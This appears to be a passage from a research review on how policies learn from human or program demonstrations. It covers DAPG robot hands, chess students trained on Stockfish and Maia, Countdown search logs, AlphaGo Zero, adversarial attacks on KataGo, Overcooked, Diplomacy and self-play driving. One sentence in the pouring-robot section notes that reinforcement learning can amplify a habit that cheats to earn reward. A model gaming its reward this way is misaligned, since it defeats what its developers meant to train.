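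Without the anchor, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, probably because of catastrophic forgetting. A policy that can't yet reach the furnace gets no reward for knowing how to use one, so training that improves its wood-chopping can overwrite the later skills. The anchor preserves those skills until the policy gets far enough to be rewarded for them.

The second row of the table looks like the near-zero case in the formula. The videos showed players smelting iron in furnaces, but the clone was so unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the materials, that reinforcement learning probably never got enough successes to reinforce. Further cloning on early-game videos, a subset of the original ones, added no new behaviours. It only made crafting and gathering more frequent, but that was enough for reinforcement learning to get past the furnace.

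Clones that performed better before reinforcement learning did not always perform better after it. Baker and colleagues also tried extra cloning on recordings of people building a simple house. This multiplied the number of crafting tables the clone made by 213, compared with 2.5 for the early-game videos, and the clone began to make stone tools. But in preliminary tests it did worse than the early-game clone after reinforcement learning, and they don't explain why. House-building recordings show a narrow kind of play, so the clone may have lost some of the variety it needed later.

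### Robot hands that move like human hands

Robot hands make it easier to see whether a policy keeps the demonstrator's way of moving, because many movements can complete the same task. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to move a ball, open a latched door, hammer in a nail and turn a pen. They collected 25 demonstrations per task from people using a virtual-reality headset and glove, except for the pen task, where the demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

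Their method, DAPG (demo augmented policy gradient), starts from a clone and adds a cloning term to each reinforcement learning update. The clones usually failed without reinforcement learning. The hammering clone could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail, and the cloning term lets the policy return to the demonstrated swing once it has learned to hold the hammer. One factor in the term's weight shrinks by 5% each round, to about 8% of its initial value by round 50.

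DAPG needed the equivalent of three to six hours of robot time to reach 90% success on each task, compared with 16 to 98 hours for reinforcement learning alone. The policies trained on reward alone moved erratically. They gripped the hammer strangely and unlatched the door with an unnatural wrist movement, while DAPG's movements looked more human. DAPG's policy also worked with a wider range of ball sizes and weights when Rajeswaran and colleagues varied them after training.

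They credit the human strategies for this robustness, but the policies they compared also had different rewards. Reinforcement learning alone failed to learn three of the tasks when rewarded only for success, so they trained those policies with a hand-designed reward for partial progress, while DAPG used the success-only reward. Some of the awkward, brittle movement may therefore come from the hand-designed reward.

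*Accelerating Interactive Human-like Manipulation Learning with GPU-based Simulation and High-quality Demonstrations* (Mosbach, Moraw and Behnke, 2022) gives a clearer example of an inherited method. A simulated robot had to get the contents of a cup into a bowl. The policy trained on reward alone learned to knock the cup over with its palm in just the right way, while the one trained with a version of DAPG tended to pour as people had in the demonstrations. Training on a hand-designed reward alone led to 98% success and DAPG to 100%, so the reward gave little reason to prefer either method.

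The anchor's weight started at 50 and shrank by 1% per epoch, so by the end of that training, after 1,000 epochs, it was only about 0.002. The policy probably kept pouring in the human way because that already worked and small changes to it earned no extra reward. An unwanted habit can persist for the same reason, and if it is a form of cheating that earns reward, reinforcement learning can amplify it.

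### When resemblance holds a policy back

Pshikhachev and colleagues used a small task to test what happens when most of the demonstrations are bad. An agent moves diagonally down a 40 × 40 grid. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, but the reward for reaching the bottom-right corner is far larger than the total penalty. In one demonstration the agent always moves right, and in up to 99 others it always moves left.

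One method they tested limits how far the policy may depart from the demonstrations and gradually relaxes the limit. It solved the easier mixtures reliably but the two worst only occasionally. Their explanation is that the policy begins by going left, as most of the demonstrations do, and by the time the limit relaxes it has no experience of going right to learn from. Their own method keeps the demonstrations in memory but learns only from those that turned out better than the agent currently expects. It solved every mixture, because the demonstrations that went left were soon no better than the agent expected, and it stopped learning from them.

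On real robots, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, compared DAPG with their own system, HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL uses off-policy learning, which can learn from stored actions whoever took them. Half of each training batch comes from human demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from the experience the robot collects during training. The system has no penalty for departing from the human actions. A person watches the robot train and takes over when it gets into trouble. Success rates on three tasks were:

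| Method | Insert a memory card | Fit a dashboard panel | Flip an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| DAPG | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| HIL-SERL without live corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that DAPG performs much like a clone because it pulls the policy's actions towards the demonstrations. This fits the first two tasks, but on the third DAPG did much better than the clone. The fairest comparison is between DAPG and HIL-SERL without corrections, since each had only 200 demonstrations. Without corrections, HIL-SERL did clearly better than DAPG on two tasks but failed completely on the dashboard. Off-policy learning can therefore do much better than a clone, but HIL-SERL's perfect scores on the memory card and the dashboard depended on human corrections during training.

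HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds across the tasks, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation policies, most of which had trained on a similar amount of demonstration and correction. Reinforcement learning usually counts a later reward for slightly less than an earlier one, so it penalizes a slow pace copied from the demonstrator. The demonstrator's route persisted more than the pace did. Luo and colleagues plotted where the gripper went as it learned to insert the memory card, and found that its positions became concentrated in a funnel around the demonstrations and corrections.

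Some recent work still keeps the policy close to its demonstrations. In the 2026 *EXPERTGEN* experiments on robot arms, Xu and colleagues used reward only to choose the starting noise of a frozen clone. The arm could therefore make only movements that the clone could generate, even if other movements would have earned more reward.

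## Chess and number puzzles: learning from a search program

Engineers can train a model on a search program's conclusions, such as a chess engine's evaluations, or on written logs of the search that led to them. A model trained on the logs can learn to search, but it may also learn the program's inefficiency.

### Chess from Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess after training only on an engine's evaluations. They took positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

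Stockfish expresses an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score of c centipawns into a chance of winning with a standard formula:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An even position gives a win probability of 50%, a lead of one pawn 59%, five pawns 86% and ten pawns 97.5%. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such position as 100%, however long the mate would take.

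They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, and trained transformers to predict which bin a move belonged in. The largest has 270 million parameters. It rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value, without examining any later position.

This student reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that labelled its data. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that when it lost to a program, the cause was usually a single tactical mistake, which programs exploit more reliably than people do.

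The type of label strongly affected how well the students played. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained three students on 40 million examples each. One predicted the values of moves, another predicted the values of positions, and the third cloned Stockfish's top move. The first two finished about 250 Elo points above the clone, enough to score about 81% against it, probably because a label naming only the best move doesn't show how good the other moves are.

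Giving the demonstrator, Stockfish, ten times as long for each move barely changed a small student's score on chess puzzles, which went from 84.0% to 83.3%. The range of positions in the data mattered much more. Ruoss and colleagues had removed duplicate positions, and when they restored the natural frequencies, so that common openings appeared repeatedly, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

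### Dithering in won positions

The student sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. In one game against a person, a small version of the model could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. The slower mate would still win if the model followed through, but it might switch to a different plan on the next turn.

An invented example shows how the labels cause this. Suppose White can force mate in five moves and is choosing between these:

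| Move | Stockfish's evaluation after the move | Win percentage | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mate in 4 | 100% | 128 |
| B | Mate in 5 | 100% | 128 |
| C | Mate in 7 | 100% | 128 |
| D | 16 pawns ahead | 99.7% | 128 |
| E | 4 pawns ahead | 81.3% | 105 |

Only move A brings mate closer. But A, B and C have identical labels, and D's is almost the same, so small prediction errors determine which of the four the student plays. If one move in four brought mate a step closer at every turn and the others didn't change the distance, a student choosing among them at random would need 20 moves on average instead of five. Each extra move is another chance to blunder or allow a draw.

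Finer bins would separate D from the rest, but would not separate A, B and C from one another, because the conversion to percentages had already made them equal. Cloning Stockfish's top move would not help either, since Ruoss and colleagues picked that move using the same percentages and broke ties arbitrarily. The student needs a target that gives a quicker mate a higher value. Stockfish distinguishes mate in three from mate in five, so the student's fault came from the way Ruoss and colleagues turned Stockfish's output into labels and was not inherited from the demonstrator.

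### Repetition and the missing history

The student's trouble with repetition has a different cause. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the student's input describes only the current board and almost nothing about earlier moves, so it doesn't show whether a position has occurred before. Better targets can't fix this, because the correct value of a move depends on that missing history. The student needs the game's history as an input, and labels that take that history into account.

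The two faults can make each other worse. A student that wanders between equally rated moves is more likely to return to an earlier position, and including its recent moves in the input might help it stick to a plan.

Ruoss and colleagues used a separate workaround for each. If a move would complete a third repetition, the program sets that move's win percentage to 50%, but the student still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition. If the student rates its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agrees, the program plays Stockfish's choice among them, so a player meant to work without search relied on a search program to finish some of its won games.

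The student's style also differed from Stockfish's. The chess masters described it as aggressive and optimistic, and said it tended to make sacrifices that set the opponent difficult problems, even when the sacrifices were unsound. One possible reason, which Ruoss and colleagues did not test, is that the student always picks the move with the highest of about 30 imperfect estimates, and this will often be a move it has overrated.

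### Human moves as the answers

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine networks that also learned from Lichess games, but with the moves people played as labels. There is one network for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, trained on 12 million games between players in that band.

The test was to predict a person's next move in about half a million positions from each band, leaving out the opening moves and moves made with under 30 seconds left. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared Maia with Stockfish limited to various search depths and with versions of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns from self-play. This is how often some of them matched human moves, each in the band where it did best:

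| Program | Best match | Rating band of that match |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Strongest Leela tested | 46.0% | 1900 |

Each Maia network predicted moves most accurately for players near the level it had trained on. Since all nine had the same design and trained on the same number of games, the differences between them must come mostly from the players. But even the shallowest version of Stockfish matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, so limiting an engine's search makes it play worse without making it play like a beginner.

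Maia also predicted blunders better than the engines did, so it learned some of the mistakes typical of the players it was trained on. Adding a short search to Maia cut its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search steers it away from moves that look natural but turn out badly, which people often play.

As with repetition, some human moves depend on more than the current board. Giving Maia the last 12 single moves raised its accuracy by about 3 points. Its successor Maia-3, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), also takes recent positions as input. It reached 57.1% on a test where the original Maia scored 51.6%, though it also has a better network.

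*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (November 2026) added the players' clock information to a model that predicts their moves. The new model beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points overall and by 4.92 points when the player was nearly out of time. Maia-3 had not trained on moves made in time trouble, so the larger gap is not a fair comparison by itself. But scrambling the clock information removed 4.3 of those points, which is good evidence that the clock helps the model predict hurried moves.

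A student can play like a beginner and still have the information it needs to play well. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that takes the player's rating as an input. They collected over a million positions in which it predicted a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy, and this accuracy barely changed with the rating setting.

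Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer to choose the best move. With the rating set below 1200, accuracy on new positions of the same kind rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So the low setting mostly changes how Maia-2 uses the information it has computed about the board. But Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so retraining might recover less from a network trained only on beginners.

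### Search written out as text

Training a model on a search program's steps requires a record of those steps. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) turned chess search trees into text and trained a model to write them. In one position, the model's direct evaluation rated the wrong move highest, while its written search found the only winning move.

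Most of the controlled experiments use a simpler game called Countdown. The player gets a few numbers and must combine all of them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. With four numbers, there are six pairs and four operations, so there are 24 possible first steps. The first step leaves three numbers and 12 possible second steps, and the second leaves two numbers and four possible third steps, for 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths.

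*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The program uses depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before going back to try another:

1. It tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. The 3 still has to be used, but 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7 both miss, so the program goes back to the start.
2. It tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 and 1, so it goes back again.
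3. It tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. Then 5 + 5 = 10, and the puzzle is solved.

An optimal solution contains only the last step, so, like the shortest path through a house, it doesn't show the student what to do after a mistake.

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained one language model on optimal solutions and another on full search logs, including the dead ends. The logs came from 12 simple search programs, and only 57% of the logs ended in a solution. Both models had the same design and were trained from scratch for the same number of steps on 500,000 puzzles. The model trained on logs solved 51.27% of new puzzles, while the one trained on optimal solutions solved 25.73%, even though its training data contained more correct answers (500,000 compared with 285,000).

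The model trained on logs was slightly less accurate than the search programs on average, but it had to do the arithmetic itself. It did not closely follow any one of the 12 programs. Gandhi and colleagues then had it attempt training puzzles and trained it on the attempts that succeeded. Three rounds of this raised its score by about 5 points, and a form of reinforcement learning raised it by about 6. The improved models solved about 4% of the hard puzzles that none of the 12 programs had solved.

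In the main comparison, the model trained on logs can try many combinations in one long answer, while the other model gets a single attempt. Some of the log-trained model's advantage may come from having more chances to find the solution.

### When copied backtracking gets in the way

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of student using the same amount of computing. One learned from depth-first search logs and wrote out a single long search. The other learned from solutions alone and made many separate attempts, and a program checked whether any of them worked. On Countdown, the student trained on solutions now did better at every computing budget.

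The student trained on logs copied the program's inefficiency. It tended to visit many dead ends on puzzles where depth-first search had visited many. The student trained on solutions needed fewer than 10 attempts for most of the puzzles it solved.

The search program also limited how good its student could become. The program skips branches that a rule of thumb marks as unpromising, which sometimes discards the path to the answer, so it solved only 57% of the puzzles. Its 17-million-parameter student solved 102 of 200 test puzzles, or 51%. Increasing the student's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters brought no improvement, whereas students trained on solutions improved with size.

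Qin and colleagues found two changes that helped. Training the student on logs from a mixture of 32 search strategies improved its performance, but it did not beat the student trained on solutions. Leaving out one intermediate step in each line of search worked better, raising the number of puzzles solved from 102 to 124 and roughly closing the gap with the student trained on solutions. The full logs had apparently taught the student to write out steps it could do internally.

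On hard Sudoku puzzles, by contrast, the student trained on logs did better. One reason is that the demonstrator was much stronger, solving about 98% of the puzzles. Another is that hard Sudoku puzzles take many more steps. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, so starting again takes little work, but a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill, and one mistake invalidates every step after it.

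Qin and colleagues tested the effect of depth by joining two Countdown puzzles, so that the player had to solve the first before starting the second. This shrank the advantage of the student trained on solutions, and sometimes reversed it. Making Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells also narrowed the gap there, but the effect was clear only for the larger of two models.

After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on puzzles it had already seen, the Countdown student trained on logs solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for its demonstrator. The student's pattern of successes and mistakes also became less like the demonstrator's.

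The same reward had a mixed effect on the student trained on solutions. The student solved 82 of the 200 test puzzles at the first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra attempts helped much less than before. A student that learned an inefficient search may therefore have more room to improve than one that never learned to search.

### Reasoning habits before reinforcement learning

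Pretrained language models differ in whether they search. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

Before this training, Qwen already checked its results, abandoned approaches that weren't working, set subgoals and reasoned backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that hardly ever appears in a successful attempt, which was also the problem in Minecraft, where the clone almost never smelted iron.

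To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on sets of 1,000 Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each set, with instructions to use particular habits and no others. After training on sets that contained backtracking, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

Two controls make this more convincing. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at roughly 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help. When Claude's examples showed the habits but all reached wrong answers, Llama did as well as it had with correct ones. Llama had learned a way of working from the small training set, and could then learn from the reward to get the answers right.

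Backtracking seems to be the most important habit, but every example set that contained any of the four habits contained backtracking, so the experiment didn't test checking or subgoals alone. When a set included all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking and reduced the other two.

The habits can also come from more general text. Gandhi and colleagues selected web pages about mathematics that showed these habits, had another model rewrite them as worked problems, and trained Llama on the result. With reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. It improved little when it had instead been trained on the same amount of mathematical text with few of the habits.

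*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examines errors in the examples more systematically. The flawed examples have wrong reasoning with the right answer, right reasoning with a wrong answer, or both wrong, and they make up from 10% to 100% of the data. The paper concludes that later reinforcement learning can undo the corrupted reasoning.

More backtracking in the examples is not always better. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), three models learned Countdown best from examples with exactly one backtrack each. Harder Sudoku puzzles needed more, and on the easiest of the three tasks, models generally did worse if the examples contained any backtracking.

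### Recent work on copied search

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) supports part of this account with a theoretical analysis of a simplified model that has to find a path through a graph. Training on shortest paths may not teach the model how to return from a wrong branch, and the time it takes to find the goal can then grow exponentially. Reinforcement learning lets it practise on its own failed paths, so it learns to backtrack efficiently. A second model can then learn the same skill by copying the first model's attempts.

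Copying a search program works well if the program is efficient. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) trained small Llama models on logs from A\*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next, and from Dijkstra's algorithm, which uses no such estimate. The models trained on A\* were more accurate and efficient than those trained on Dijkstra's. On the problems they solved, models searched about as efficiently as the algorithm they copied, so most of their failures came from errors in carrying out the search.

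A student can also copy the appearance of a search without using it to find the answer. *Position* (2025) describes models trained on mazes, each paired with an A\* log and a solution. Models trained only on examples whose log came from a different maze solved mazes as well as models trained on the correct logs, and sometimes better. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) checked the logs that such models wrote and found that every log broke the rules of A\*.

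This seems to conflict with the Countdown results, where the student's mistakes closely followed the search program's. The format of the answers may explain the difference. In the maze experiments, the model writes a log and then a separate plan, so it can produce a correct plan after a meaningless log. In Countdown, the log itself has to contain the solution, so a student that searches badly can't make up for it in a separate answer.

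## Self-play: Go, cooperative cooking, Diplomacy and driving

In self-play, a network plays against itself, trains on the games, and uses what it has learned to play the next ones. The demonstrator therefore improves along with the student, whereas Stockfish stayed the same throughout the chess experiments. No person supplies any moves in self-play, so the policy can't copy human mistakes, but it also learns only from its own games.

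### How AlphaGo Zero makes its own demonstrations

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started from random play and knew only the rules. Its network takes a position and produces a probability p(a) for each move a, along with a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. Training repeats these steps:

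1. The best network so far plays against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. Each simulation follows a line of play to a new position, which the network evaluates. The search favours moves that have led to good evaluations, with a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried.
2. The program records π(a), the share of simulations that went to each move, and uses these visit counts to choose its move.
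3. At the end of the game, the program labels every position with z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. The network trains on positions from recent games. If the new version wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the old one, it plays the next round.

The training loss is

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the predicted value towards the result. The second is the behaviour-cloning loss, except that the demonstrator provides a probability distribution over moves instead of a single move. The third keeps the network's parameters θ small to limit overfitting.

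Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The search finds that A leads to trouble a few moves later, so it spends 1,200 simulations on B, 320 on A and 80 on C. The new targets are 75% for B, 20% for A and 5% for C. The next network will tend to give B the highest probability before any search, which leaves more of the search for the moves that follow B.

The search makes the demonstrator much stronger than its student. In a tournament, the finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network without search had 3,055.

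The games cover the positions that arise when two equally strong players evaluate positions the same way. AlphaGo Zero adds some variety by choosing each of its first 30 moves with probability proportional to how often the search visited it, and by adding random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. After move 30 it always plays the most visited move, and it usually resigns games that are clearly lost. A plan that the network rates poorly will therefore seldom appear in the data, even if it would work.

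### Comparison with a network trained on human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on amateur games from an online server. They tested how often each network's favourite move was the one a professional had played:

| Network | Matched the professional's move |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-play for three days | 49.0% |
| Larger network, self-play for 40 days | 51.3% |

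The self-play program matched human moves less often than the player trained on human games, but it played better and was beating that player within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

The gap in matching is only three to five percentage points, probably because much of what professionals do is good Go. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of their standard corner sequences, but later preferred variations that nobody had known. It also learned things in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are long chases across the board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training.

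The human-trained network had no self-play training to help it improve on its demonstrators, so this comparison mixes the effects of the data source and the training method. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it started from human games and then used the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed inputs, so the result doesn't prove that starting from human games made it weaker.

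### Giving away points when ahead

In AlphaGo Zero's training, z is 1 for a win, whether by half a point or 50 points, and −1 for a loss. The expected value of z is 2P − 1, where P is the chance of winning, so training doesn't reward a larger margin of victory.

Suppose the program is 20 points ahead. One move keeps all 20 points and wins 98.0% of the time. A more defensive move gives up eight points but wins 98.5% of the time. The expected z is 0.96 for the first move and 0.97 for the second, so the program plays the second. Go players call such moves "slack". The chess network that was slow to finish won positions had a similar problem.

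KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns in a similar way, but its search adds a reward for the expected score, smaller than the reward for winning. If two moves have nearly the same chance of winning, KataGo tends to choose the one that wins by more. The score term can't help much when the network is wrong about which stones are safe, because the expected score is then wrong too.

### Positions that KataGo misjudges

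In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, idealised self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how far this holds for the Go program KataGo by training attackers solely to beat it. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from the attacker's own moves. When searching ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

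One attacker got KataGo to end the game too early, but a simple rule about passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the repaired program. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

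Against KataGo without search, the ring attack won all 1,048 test games. With 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one simulation of the search), KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attack still won 97% of games. At 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker isn't good at Go in general, and human amateurs can beat it. It used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap.

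Self-play may have missed this weakness because both players shared it. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, the copy on the other side is unlikely to attack it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the evaluation.

### Three attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tested two more defenses.

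For one of them, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. These are the results for this repair and for the official KataGo networks:

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
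| May 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | A different trick, involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The number of visits varies too much between rows for the table to show a trend, but every network remained vulnerable to a new attacker. Training the attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network it beat.

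The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. The ring attack also beat the transformer version. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely remaining cause, since playing an identical opponent may discourage exploration.

I would not blame missing coverage alone.

The network that went through nine rounds had trained on many games with rings, but it still lost to small variations that are no harder for people. It seems to have learned the particular rings in its training games, but not the general rule. Separating the two causes would require attacking an equally strong network trained without self-play.

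The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to the versions of KataGo people use in 2026.

### Partners in the kitchen

In cooperative games, a policy trained by self-play can fail even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose two cooks share a kitchen with a narrow ring-shaped corridor. They do equally well if both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. During self-play, the policy settles on one direction, say clockwise, and scores perfectly with its copy, but it will keep colliding with a person who walks anticlockwise.

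In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll et al. (2019) trained a model to mimic human players in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players prepare and serve soup. They then compared self-play agents with agents designed to play alongside that model. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but significantly worse than the other agents when paired with the human model.

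That test favours agents designed for the human model, so the results with real people matter more. Those results showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Carroll and colleagues attribute the gains to agents adapting to what their partner was doing.

Training with a varied group of self-play partners doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained this way whose human partner wanted to make tomato soup. The agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all been trying to maximise the score, so none had insisted on tomatoes regardless of the score.

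The choice of training partners can make a large difference, though. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen. One agent, CoMeDi, trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. It was the only agent to score higher than an expert human partner, but the evidence for its lead is weak because the sample was small and the p-value was 0.045.

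### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game about war and alliances in Europe. Seven players write orders in secret and carry them out at the same time, and they usually need one another's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they can only signal their intentions through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game it played poorly with agents other than itself, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). The same paper reports that self-play made an earlier agent stronger in games with other self-play agents but weaker in games with agents that imitated people.

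The guarantee for idealised self-play covers only two-player games with opposed interests. In seven-player Diplomacy, a strategy that works well among copies of itself can fail among people who expect different signals and alliances.

In another DORA experiment, a fixed network trained on human games proposed moves during self-play. This improved the agent's results against human-like models, and so did stopping self-play early. Both results suggest that self-play gradually moves away from strategies that work with people, though they were preliminary and the opponents were models, not people.

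Later agents used the KL penalty described earlier, with a clone of human players as the anchor. Adding the penalty to search produced an agent that predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and was substantially stronger. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that anchoring both search and learning to the clone led to Diplomacy agents that coordinated better with people.

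### Driving without human examples

Driving also depends on shared conventions, so self-play might be expected to do badly at it. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, found the opposite. At Apple, they built a fast simulator called Gigaflow and trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, with up to 150 road users on each map. The policy then beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks without training on any of them:

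| Benchmark | Best earlier score | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 at most | 99.2 |

The nuPlan and Waymax scenes start from recordings of real traffic. In Waymax, the self-play policy collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a policy trained to imitate human drivers. This is the strongest evidence here that a policy can perform well without human demonstrations, even in a world that people designed for themselves.

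Both benchmarks use recordings of human driving, but a car-following rule controls the other cars once the scene begins, so the policy doesn't have to negotiate with real drivers or accurate simulations of them. It also receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images.

A separate test measured how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human traffic. The self-play policy scored 0.62, between 0.50 for a policy that never moves and 0.72 for the recordings. On speed alone, it scored 0.26 and the recordings scored 0.56. So the policy avoided collisions well but did not match human speeds.

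### Why driving went better

Gigaflow's road users share one network but behave differently because each receives its own random weights for the parts of its reward. Some drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Each can observe its own weights but not the others'. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The policy therefore can't rely on others to act as it would. KataGo, by contrast, always played an opponent with the same evaluations and the same goal.

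The number of players alone can't explain how well self-play transfers to human-like players, because it transferred worse in Diplomacy than in Go, which has only two players. Adding more identical players may only make their shared convention more stable. A convention that works only among copies is less useful when the players vary.

Gigaflow's reward also contains a good deal of human knowledge, with terms for staying in the lane, driving in the right direction and stopping at red lights. The policy therefore learned from the reward much of what it might have learned from human recordings.

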